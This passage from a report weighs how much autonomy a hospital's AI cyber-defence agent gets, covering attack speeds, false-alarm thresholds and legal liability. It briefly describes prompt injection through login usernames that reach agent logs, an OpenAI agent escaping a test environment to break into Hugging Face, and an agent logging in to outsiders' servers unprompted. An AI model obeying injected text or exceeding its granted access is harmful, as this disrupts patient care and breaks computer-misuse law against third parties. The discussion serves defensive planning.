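The 22-second median applies to few attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that only 9% of Mandiant's investigations involved such a hand-over. The median was more than eight hours in 2022, and it fell because the first gang now often installs the second gang's software during the break-in. The second gang may not use it for a while. In one 2025 case, the second gang became active about 70 minutes later, then destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as warnings of a second intrusion and cleaning up before an attacker starts working by hand. In the hospital,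 isolating the clerk's laptop at the first alert would do that at a low C.

The averages for breakout are more relevant to the hospital's night shift. An intruder who entered at 02:10 and took 29 minutes would reach a second system at 02:39, a minute before the analyst noticed the login on the pharmacy server. At the median pace in Sophos's cases, the same intruder would reach Active Directory at about 05:34. At these speeds, a half-hour delay would give the intruder time to reach a second system but not Active Directory, and one more infected computer would do far less harm than the loss of every login in three hospitals. CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the number of intrusions behind its average, and an average doesn't show how many attacks were much slower.

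Waiting for approval is riskier at night. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, when fewer people are around to respond. The same alert could justify immediate action at 02:40 but not at 14:00, when the chief pharmacist is down the corridor to ask.

The three- and 14-day figures weaken the case for acting at once. An intruder who has been inside for two weeks will often do little extra damage in the next half hour, so D may be small, unless the alert signals that encryption has begun. Faster response also doesn't shorten the time before the first alert, though better detection would.

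The time available to respond is shrinking. CrowdStrike's average breakout time fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*. It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Sophos found no major change in attackers' behaviour from AI, although its cases end in October 2025. A year later, Microsoft said that AI had shortened data theft, the search for passwords and movement between computers from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). The article gives no sample for that claim, and Microsoft recommends investing in AI-based defence, which it sells.

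One case from late June 2026 offers some support. CyberScoop reports that researchers at the security company Sysdig found an extortion attack that an AI agent ran from reconnaissance to the ransom note, though the agent did not do every step. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), an analyst at a rival company, Expel, objects that a person still directed the agent and was apparently unskilled, since the attack stored no decryption keys and gave no payment address. That lack of skill would be little comfort to victims, because without keys even the attacker could not restore their files.

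The hospital's safest assumption is that D for early containment has grown and may keep growing. It should recalculate the thresholds at least once a year, using its own response times rather than a vendor's fastest times.

### How often automated containment is wrong

There is much less evidence about C and p than about speed. ReliaQuest says that its customers contain attacks in four minutes on average with AI agents, against 16 hours by hand. It gave Infosecurity Magazine no figure for how many of those containments hit something harmless. An agent could achieve a fast average by isolating every computer at the first alert, even if many of those alerts were false. The agents may also have handled simpler incidents than the people did, because the comparison was not a trial.

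Laboratory results measure an agent's skill better than they measure how often it acts wrongly. The recovery rates in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response* and BlueSTAR's successful defences don't show how often either system would disconnect a harmless server. A practice range exists to stage attacks, whereas in the hospital they are a tiny fraction of what the agent sees.

Simulators can also make an agent look better than it is by giving it information that no real defender has. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States examined CybORG, a simulator used to train defence agents by trial and error. By default, the defending agent saw every action the attacker took. The researchers added detection probabilities they considered realistic, such as 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process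 and 5% for a new login session. This markedly affected the agent's performance. They warn that an agent may fail on a real network unless its training matches what it will be able to see there.

Oesch and colleagues also built a version in which the agent receives alerts from existing detection tools instead of raw activity. The false alarm rate of those tools can be adjusted. With perfect detectors, this version did at least as well as the original. A hospital would learn more from a run set to its own false alarm rate.

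So the hospital has to measure p for itself. The most direct way is to run the agent on live data without letting it act, record every isolation it would have made, and have someone check each one. For the imaging server, acting at once is worthwhile only if at least four in ten of those isolations are right, assuming a perfect reviewer. The hospital can use the agent's stated confidence instead only if it has checked that too. For example, about 40 in 100 of the alerts that the agent rates at 40% should prove real.

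Attacks on the imaging server are rare, however, and the hospital may see none in a year. The recorded decisions would then show how often the agent would have isolated a healthy server, but not whether it would recognise an attack. Staged attacks can partly test that, but they can't show how often real attacks happen, because the hospital chooses how many to stage.

### When the harm is to patients

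The $400,000 for the imaging server might include cancelled appointments, overtime and repeated scans. It doesn't include harm to a stroke patient whose scan arrives too late, and adding a sum for her injury would mean that a large enough financial saving could justify it. Refusing to act whenever a patient might be hurt doesn't solve this, because the ransomware can hurt patients too.

The hospital can also run the formula in clinical units, since it works in any unit that C and D share. Suppose that, on average, a wrongful isolation delays ten urgent scans and a half-hour wait during a real attack delays 40. The threshold in scans is 10/50, or 20%, compared with 40% in money. Below 20%, waiting is better on both measures, and above 40%, acting is. In between, isolating the server is better for patients but worse for the budget. The hospital's managers and clinicians should make that choice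 beforehand, rather than leave an engineer to make it by picking a price for a delayed scan.

Delayed scans also differ from one another, and averages don't show who bears the risk. The pass/fail test for physical harm should still apply to devices attached to patients, whatever the value of p.

### When one mistake hits many machines

The formula assumes that alerts are independent. That is reasonable for two unrelated laptops, where the agent's mistakes are spread over the year and technicians fix them one by one. But if one detection rule flags 2,000 laptops in a minute, the alerts are either all true or, if the rule is faulty, all false.

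Multiplying both C and D by 2,000 leaves the threshold at about 1%, so the formula would still allow the agent to isolate all 2,000. But losing $1 million in one morning is different from losing it over several years. The real cost is also likely to be higher than $1 million, because wards that would normally borrow a laptop from the next office may find that none are available.

A person's check is unusually valuable here because examining three of the laptops might take ten minutes and would probably settle the question for all 2,000. The cap on isolations proposed earlier would leave time for that check. If the malware spreads in seconds, ten minutes may be too long. The hospital would then do better to let the agent block only the type of connection the malware uses to spread, which would leave the laptops working.

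### When the attacker wants the defence to act

An attacker who cannot break into the imaging server might still get the hospital's own agent to disconnect it by making the server look infected. The alert would be true in the sense that an attacker caused it, but isolating the server would prevent no damage, so D would be zero and the hospital would still bear all of C.

This also makes the calculation of p unreliable. Past records might show that a traffic pattern came from a real infection nine times out of ten. Once attackers learn that the pattern triggers isolation, they can produce it deliberately, and the records no longer predict whether an infection is real. Attackers can easily test for the trigger by producing the pattern on an unimportant laptop and watching whether the laptop goes offline.

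Attackers can also manipulate agents built on language models, because these agents read text that outsiders write. For example, an attacker can enter a false instruction to the agent as the username in a login attempt, which can then appear in a log the agent reads. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. These attacks show that criminals already manipulate AI tools through what the tools read, although they did not provoke a defence into harming its owner. An attacker who takes over the agent itself does not need to trick it. According to Coker, Microsoft warns that such an attacker inherits the trust that other services place in the agent.

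Attackers can manipulate the human reviewer too. Axelsson mentions the old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could send the hospital's analyst 40 harmless alerts before the one that matters. By then r may be low, so the formula would seem to favour letting the agent act alone, which could be what the attacker wants.

One defence is to ask who could produce each signal. Anyone on the internet can make failed logins or send traffic with a forged return address, but an attacker has to control the imaging server to encrypt files on it. The hospital can let signals that anyone can produce trigger only actions with a low C, such as slowing down logins, and require evidence that an outsider can't fake before the agent does anything with a high C. It should test this by paying someone to try to make the agent disconnect the server without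 breaking into the server.

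## Find out who pays when an automated defence does damage

Suppose the wrongful isolation of the imaging server, which kept new scans from doctors for 26 minutes, delayed treatment for a stroke patient. She now has a weak arm that faster treatment might have prevented. She may claim compensation from the hospital. The hospital may try to recover that money, and its own losses, from the vendor that sold it the agent or from an outside security company that ran it.

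English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. The fullest guide to what they might do is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026. It deals with unintended harm. The statement does not bind courts, but they have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who advised on the new statement.

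The UKJT reasons that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so any liability has to rest with a person or an organisation. Liability can come from responsibilities they accepted, usually in a contract, or from duties imposed on them, usually by the law of negligence. The UKJT thinks these existing rules are adequate for AI.

### The patient against the hospital

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the required standard, that this failure caused her loss, and that the loss was foreseeable.

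If the hospital is in England, its duty to its patients is easy to establish. The UKJT adds that this duty is non-delegable, so the hospital can hand the work to someone else but keeps the responsibility. In its example, an NHS trust that uses another company's AI diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming a defect in the tool. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps.

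It is less clear that this covers a defence agent. The barrister Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the trust is liable for the diagnostic tool because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has agreed to provide. The hospital would argue that its agent protects computers and does not diagnose patients. The patient would reply that a timely scan is part of her care, whatever interrupts it. Her argument seems stronger if the agent disrupts an imaging server than if it disrupts the payroll system.

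If she loses that argument, she has to show that the hospital was careless. Under the Bolam test, English courts judge a professional decision by whether a responsible body of the profession would have supported it. That body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a court will look at whether the hospital checked the tool before using it, whether staff understood it, and whether anyone supervised its outputs. A hospital that allowed the agent to isolate this server at level 4 would have to explain why. A written calculation of thresholds, agreed with clinicians, would help, though a court could still find that the hospital had weighed the risks badly.

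The autonomy level also changes whose conduct the court examines. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so at level 2 the patient could argue that the analyst approved the isolation carelessly. The agent is not a person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. At level 4 the patient would therefore have to challenge the earlier decision to let it act alone. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests, however, that American courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents acting for a user.

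Her claim may fail on causation even if the hospital was plainly careless. Suppose that 60 in 100 patients like her recover well if treated on time, and 55 do after a 26-minute delay. Of the 45 who do badly after the delay, 40 would have done badly anyway. The chance that the delay caused her disability is 5 in 45, or about 11%, but an English civil court requires more than 50%.

Courts sometimes relax this test and ask whether a breach of duty "materially contributed" to the damage. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why they could not do so for AI. But Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the rule as covering cases where several parties' breaches each contributed to one harm. Here the other cause was the stroke, so the rule might not help her.

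Mandagere explains that if a defendant's failure to keep evidence makes a fact hard to prove, courts may read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Experts may also be able to rerun the agent with different inputs or safeguards to find out what it would have done, but the hospital can only benefit from this if it has kept the alerts, the settings and the exact version of the model.

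The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. However, developers and deployers will usually not be liable when criminals misuse an AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The UKJT compares them to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable if someone uses its knife in a stabbing.

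A case where an attacker tricks the agent into isolating the server falls somewhere between the two. The hospital would blame the attacker, but the UKJT makes an exception for anyone who could and should have prevented the misuse. Attackers are known to manipulate AI tools through what the tools read, so a hospital that never tested for this would have a weak defence.

### The hospital against the vendor

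The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that develop, sell and use AI. The hospital has to prove that the vendor broke a promise and that this caused its loss. If the vendor promised that the agent would isolate only computers on an approved list, one log entry could prove the breach. If it promised only reasonable skill and care, the hospital would need experts to show that the vendor had designed or tested the agent carelessly, because an agent can make a wrong decision even when nobody was careless.

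Even a hospital that wins its claim against the vendor may recover little. Suppose $250,000 of the $400,000 loss from the wrongful isolation is income from cancelled appointments. The contract excludes lost income, so the hospital can claim only the other $150,000. The contract also caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $120,000, so the hospital bears the remaining $280,000 of its loss. If it also owes the patient $1 million, the same cap may apply to that sum unless the vendor separately agreed to cover such claims. Clyde & Co calls these promises, known as indemnities, crucial in contracts for AI tools.

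The hospital may have another way to recover some of the compensation it pays the patient. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a party that has paid for harm seek a share from another that is liable for the same harm. The hospital would have to show that the vendor was also liable to the patient. The UKJT says that the developer of a narrowly targeted tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. It had a scan-reading tool in mind, but a company that sells hospitals an agent able to disconnect servers should also foresee that disconnecting them might hurt someone.

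The vendor can argue that the hospital was partly at fault. In a negligence claim, this can reduce the damages but never eliminate them. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two of the UKJT's examples of user fault: ignoring the instructions and warnings, and failing to step in when errors first appear. If the manual says to keep servers at level 2 and the hospital chose level 4, the vendor will cite the manual as evidence of the hospital's fault.

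Many vendors build their agents on another company's general-purpose model, and the UKJT thinks that company is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman calls these vendors the "squeezed middle", because customers want them to accept liability that they can't pass on to the model's developer. The hospital should therefore check whether a small vendor could afford to cover the liability it accepts.

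### When an outside company runs the agent

Many organisations pay a managed security provider to watch their networks, and the provider may also run the agent. The hospital's contract claim would then depend on who controlled the decision. The provider might argue that the hospital had approved level 4 for test machines, and that the hospital's own equipment list recorded the imaging server as a test machine. The contract would settle much of this beforehand if it stated the autonomy level for each class of action, who may change that level, and who keeps the equipment list accurate.

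A provider can also make the same mistake for every customer at once. In a hypothetical case, a faulty detection rule isolates servers at 200 customers and costs each of them $400,000, for a total of $80 million. If each contract caps the provider's liability at $120,000, the provider owes $24 million. If it has $10 million of insurance and few other assets, each customer gets about $50,000, less than half of what it is owed. A customer can ask for the real figures before it signs.

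People outside these contracts may get nothing. Suppose a private clinic sends its scans through the hospital's server and loses a morning's fees. English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss when neither party has accepted responsibility towards the other. The UKJT says the risk of harm "lies where it falls" if nobody is at fault and the harm is outside the narrow scope of strict product liability.

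An agent can also damage a third party's computers. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the UKJT statement alongside the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent left a testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The firm expects judges to reject the defence that "the AI did it" and to ask about controls, testing and supervision. Criminal law on unauthorised access may also apply.

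### Product liability in Britain and the EU

Product liability is a form of strict liability, which means a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the claimant cannot prove carelessness. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. An agent built into a firewall appliance might therefore be covered, while the same agent sold as a cloud service probably would not. That distinction is hard to justify to a patient harmed by the agent. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rule.

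The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors in negligence claims, wants AI tools to count as products. It warns in eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* that doctors could otherwise become a "liability sink" for the technology's mistakes. The society has an interest in the matter, but the same could happen to a security analyst who approves an agent's recommendations.

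The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, so the vendor of a defence agent can be liable as its manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

If the hospital were in an EU country, the stroke patient would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must also consider any failure to prevent it. An agent could therefore be defective if it misses an attack or if it disconnects a healthy server.

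The directive leaves it uncertain how many mistakes people are entitled to expect. With a 40% threshold for the imaging server, an agent could be wrong in half of its isolations and still reduce the hospital's expected losses. The vendor would say that the agent was working as designed, but the patient could answer that she never agreed to that trade-off.

Several rules make her task easier:

- The vendor can have to disclose evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
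- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
- The vendor cannot reduce its liability to her because an attacker also contributed to the damage.
- No contract can limit what it owes her.

The vendor can rebut the presumptions, and the recovery figures that weakened her English claim would help it here too. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. It generally can't escape liability by showing that a later software update under its control introduced the defect.

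A deployer can also become a manufacturer. The definition includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, and can include one that substantially modifies a bought product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A hospital should take advice on this before it builds its own agent or gives a bought one dangerous new powers.

The hospital cannot recover its own $400,000 under the directive, for two reasons. Only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation, and the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not overtime or cancelled appointments. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and all data used professionally, so the hospital could not claim even if the agent wiped its image archive. However, someone who has legally taken over an injured person's claim can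 bring it, so a hospital or insurer that compensated the patient might recover that money from the vendor.

| Loss from the wrongful isolation | Negligence in England | Contract | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's disability | Possible against the hospital, harder against the vendor | She has none with the vendor | Possible against the vendor, if the agent was defective |
| The hospital's lost income and overtime | Usually not recoverable | Recoverable within the exclusions and the cap | Not covered |
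| The private clinic's lost fees | Usually not recoverable | Only if its agreement with the hospital covers them | Not covered |

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In the second half of 2026, the law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Northern Ireland must implement it by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that countries differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm and the disclosure of evidence, and predicts that some claimants will choose where to sue based on these differences.

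### The CrowdStrike outage and Delta's lawsuit

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, the software that guards its customers' computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. The lawsuits that followed show what happens to claims for large business losses when defensive software does the damage, though they can't show how a court would judge an AI agent's choices, because no agent's decision caused the crashes.

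Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, by far the most of any American airline, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Fortune (2024) reported that the US transport department opened an inquiry into why Delta took longer to recover than its competitors. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's old IT systems and said that the airline had refused their help. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 over losses of about $500 million, and CrowdStrike countersued.

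Delta alleged that CrowdStrike barely tested the update, sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let two main claims proceed, for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) and for computer trespass. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* quotes her noting Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error.

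At that stage, the judge was deciding only whether Delta's allegations, if true, would support a claim. She did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, Georgia judges can dismiss a claim only if they are certain that it could not succeed. The same article reports that she dismissed the claims for fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports more narrowly that she dismissed some of the fraud points.

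The contract may matter more than any of this. According to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that the contract's terms will cap any damages, in which case Delta could win and still recover only a small part of its $500 million. The trespass claim also depends partly on the contract, because CrowdStrike argues, according to ch-aviation, that the subscription agreement allowed it to access and update Delta's systems. The hospital's contract should therefore require separate permissions for updates to the agent and for the agent's own actions, and let the hospital test each update on a few machines first.

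A judge dismissed passengers' case against CrowdStrike in June 2025, and investors' case against the company also failed, Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek. In January 2026 a federal judge let passengers suing Delta pursue some claims that the court had previously dismissed, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026). Delta's own case against CrowdStrike was heading for the exchange of evidence and a trial after the 2025 ruling, and no later ruling seems to have settled who pays.

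### When failing to automate is negligent

Fear of such claims might persuade the hospital to keep its agent at level 1, but a patient harmed by ransomware could then ask why the hospital had no agent able to stop it.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device.

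In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand turned the idea into a formula. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < PL.

For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose the hospital's agent costs $300,000 a year and its wrongful actions are expected to cost another $100,000, so B is $400,000. If a serious attack would cause $10 million of harm, the hospital should have the agent if it cuts the yearly chance of such an attack by more than four percentage points.

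The threshold for acting at once applies the same formula to one alert, where the burden of immediate isolation is (1 − p)C and the harm it avoids is pD. If the alert on the imaging server had a 90% chance of being real, a hospital would have trouble defending a half-hour wait that risked an expected $540,000 to avoid an expected $40,000. However, courts rarely calculate so exactly, and in a patient's lawsuit the harm that matters is to patients, not to the hospital's income.

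English law can reach a similar result. The UKJT says that a professional could be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. Its example is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumours. A&O Shearman's lawyers object that professionals should normally use their own judgement to choose tools, and expect liability only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome.

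An essay in Noema magazine argues that American negligence law holds AI developers liable only when they skip well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. If courts treated deployers the same way, the hospital would be fairly safe keeping the imaging server at level 2, because official guidance still advises organisations to use agents for low-risk tasks. Automatically blocking known malicious domains is cheap, easy to undo and consistent with that guidance, so a hospital that left it to two tired analysts would be more exposed to liability. The law requires reasonable care rather than autonomy as such, so a third analyst at night might satisfy it just as well.

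### What insurance may leave out

When an automated defence wrongly isolates a system, the hospital's insurance may not cover all the losses. Its medical liability policy might pay the patient but not replace lost income. Its cyber policy might replace income lost to an attack, but here the hospital's own defence caused the loss and there was no attack. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor exclude losses from decisions made with AI, and advises insurers to review their wording.

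Some insurers can now explicitly exclude losses from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance from January 2026. These were not written for cyber policies, and there seems to be no standard exclusion or requirement for defence agents yet.

The hospital should ask its insurers to answer three questions in writing. Does the cyber policy cover an outage that the agent caused when nobody was attacking? Does any policy exclude injuries to patients caused by a computer system? Would the hospital have to report raising a class of actions from level 2 to level 4? An insurer that learns of such a change only after an accident may refuse to pay.

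### Should liability follow autonomy?

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes assigning liability according to how autonomous an agent is. It sorts agents into five levels based on the range of their tasks, who decides when and how they act, and which outside systems they can reach. The user remains largely liable at levels 1 and 2. Responsibility starts to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at level 5, possibly under strict liability. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, which protects the person in the car from liability while the car drives itself.

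The main argument for this is that whoever controls a risk should pay for it, because they can reduce it. Developers would then have a reason to build in approval steps, audit trails and emergency overrides. The Future of Life Institute (2023) similarly argues that providers should bear more liability than operators when the providers know more about how a system was tested and what data it was trained on. That fits the hospital's situation, since it can see the agent's decisions but not its training.

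Interface's brief acknowledges weaknesses in the idea. Users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected someone else to pay. British law requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they use the roads, but nobody authorises AI agents in this way. Regulatory approval can itself limit lawsuits, as it does for some medical devices in the United States. There is also no reliable way yet to measure an agent's level of autonomy. The brief puts level 3 among the levels where responsibility begins to shift in one place, and among those where the user is still in charge in another.

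Defence agents complicate the proposal because the deployer often chooses their autonomy level. The hospital could change the imaging server from level 2 to level 4 in a settings menu. Under a simple version of the proposal, that would move liability to the vendor, even though the hospital made the change and the software stayed the same. A single grade also wouldn't describe an agent whose level varies by type of action.

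The UKJT's approach avoids some of this by considering both how autonomous the system was and how much supervision the parties should have exercised. A hospital that switched off the approval step against the vendor's advice would look careless, and so would a vendor that shipped the agent at level 4 by default and kept quiet about its false isolations. But nobody can be sure who is liable until a court has examined the facts.

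*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) usefully distinguishes people who chose to rely on an agent from outsiders whom it harms. The hospital chose to rely on its agent and could negotiate the price and terms, so it is fair to divide its $400,000 loss between it and the vendor according to control and contract. The stroke patient made no such choice and cannot know who set the level. She should be able to claim full compensation from either the hospital or the vendor, who can then settle their shares between themselves.

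## Check what the law forbids outside your own systems

The hospital may owe someone money if the agent makes a mistake on the hospital's own network. But if the agent enters someone else's computer, people at the hospital may have committed a crime, even if the agent was right about the attack.

### Why the edge of the network matters

Suppose the intruder's program sends stolen files to a dental practice's server that the same intruder has broken into. Deleting the program from the clerk's laptop is part of the analyst's job, but the dentist never agreed to let her delete the stolen files from the practice's server. Under both American and British criminal law, whether that deletion is a crime depends on the dentist's agreement.

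The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation covers, and obtaining information from it. It also forbids sending a program or command to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation (U.S. Code, 2008, still in force). The CFAA makes no exception for the victim of an attack.

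Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains similar prohibitions. Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access that you know is unauthorised. Section 3 makes it an offence to do something you know is unauthorised if you intend to impair a computer or are reckless about impairing it. Consent must come from someone entitled to control the computer, and the Act provides no defence of good motives for either offence.

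The United States also has a law specifically about defence, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a private organisation to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on those of another organisation that consents in writing. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) excludes from that term any measure that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to the system of someone who has not consented.

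The legal boundary therefore depends on ownership and consent, and it may differ from the layout of the physical network. A scanner in the hospital's basement may belong to a supplier, and the hospital may control a cloud server in another country. The hospital's equipment list should record who owns each system and what the owner has agreed to in writing.

Under the 2015 Act, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* bars lawsuits over monitoring and over sharing information about threats, if the organisation follows the Act's rules. It doesn't bar lawsuits over defensive measures, so if the hospital were American, the stroke patient could still sue over the isolated imaging server.

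The Act may also expire soon. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), and now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives' defence bill would renew it until 2035 and address AI used for cybersecurity, but the Senate has not begun to debate its own version. Senator Rand Paul wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the Act lapsed again, an American hospital would lose the special protection for monitoring and sharing, but it could still isolate its own laptops, because the CFAA doesn't forbid people to act on computers they control.

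### From decoys to the attacker's server

| Action | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a decoy on the hospital's own network | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trace the attacker through the hospital's logs and public records | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trace the attacker by logging in to someone else's computer | Crime without the owner's consent | Crime without the owner's consent |
| Share indicators of an attack | Allowed, with protection from lawsuits under the 2015 Act | Outside the Computer Misuse Act, but data protection law applies |
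| Remove malware from a third party's machine | Needs the owner's consent, in writing under the 2015 Act | Needs the owner's consent |
| Disable the attacker's server | Crime unless a government authorises it | Crime unless a government authorises it |

A decoy can act outside the hospital's own systems after someone steals it. Suppose the agent creates a fake patient file that contacts the hospital when anyone opens it and reports the reader's internet address. If a thief opens the file, the hospital's code runs on a computer the hospital doesn't own. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, first introduced in the US Congress in 2017, would have expressly protected some beacons of this kind, but it didn't pass. The British offence is broad enough that it might cover such a file. A decoy that wiped the thief's disk would be illegal in both countries. The hospital should restrict the agent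 to a few decoy designs that a lawyer has approved.

An agent told to trace the stolen files might find the password to the dentist's server in the intruder's program and try it. Logging in could be an offence in either country, even if the agent changed nothing, because the intruder had no right to give anyone access. The agent can instead look up who registered the address and draft a message to the dentist or the company that hosts the server.

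Indicators are technical details that help others recognise the same attack, such as the address the hidden program contacted. Before sharing them, an American organisation must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It can have a person review each indicator or use software that removes this information, so an agent could lawfully share indicators without waiting for human review. A hospital has to be careful because a line from a server log can contain a patient's name. The 2015 Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which matters more to competing banks than to hospitals.

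Well-meant action is most likely to cause trouble when the agent removes malware from another organisation's computer. The private clinic that sends scans through the hospital's server might have an infected computer that keeps reinfecting the server. The clinic gave the hospital a password for that computer, but only for transferring images. If the agent used it to delete the malware and the computer stopped working, the hospital would have damaged a machine it had no permission to repair. The hospital could ask the clinic in advance for written permission that names the computers and the permitted steps. Without that permission, the agent should block the clinic's connection at the hospital's end and phone someone.

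Disabling the attacker's server can carry up to ten years in prison under either country's law. It might also achieve little, since the attacker may have other servers ready. Blocking the server's address at the hospital's firewall would cut off the same connection without accessing anyone else's machine.

### When the software chose the step

If the hospital tells its agent to break into whichever server an attack comes from, the hospital can't defend itself by saying the agent chose the server, because section 1 of the British Act doesn't require the offender to have any particular computer in mind.

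The case is harder when an agent told only to stop the attack logs in to the dentist's server on its own initiative, and nobody at the hospital intended or knew about the login. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, liability under the CFAA requires knowledge or intent, and no case has yet addressed criminal liability for an AI agent's autonomous hacking.

An American prosecutor might argue wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. If the hospital's agent proposed six times to log in to outside servers during a trial on live data, and a manager responded by switching off the report that listed such proposals, he would have trouble claiming that he didn't know what the agent would do. He would have a good answer to the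 prosecutor's argument if he had instead removed the agent's ability to connect to outside servers.

A person who gives an agent a password may not be entitled to authorise its access. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued the maker of Comet, an AI browser that shopped in customers' accounts with the customers' permission. Amazon had expressly withdrawn its own permission and tried to restrict the access. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. According to the article, the court applied the ordinary law on computer access, and its decision did not depend on whether a person had directed each visit.

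A working password therefore doesn't prove that the hospital has permission to use a system. A scanner supplier might end the hospital's access to its maintenance portal by letter but forget to delete the account. If the agent found the old password and used it during an attack, the supplier could use the letter as evidence that the hospital no longer had permission. The hospital should remove the agent's access to such passwords on the day the permission ends.

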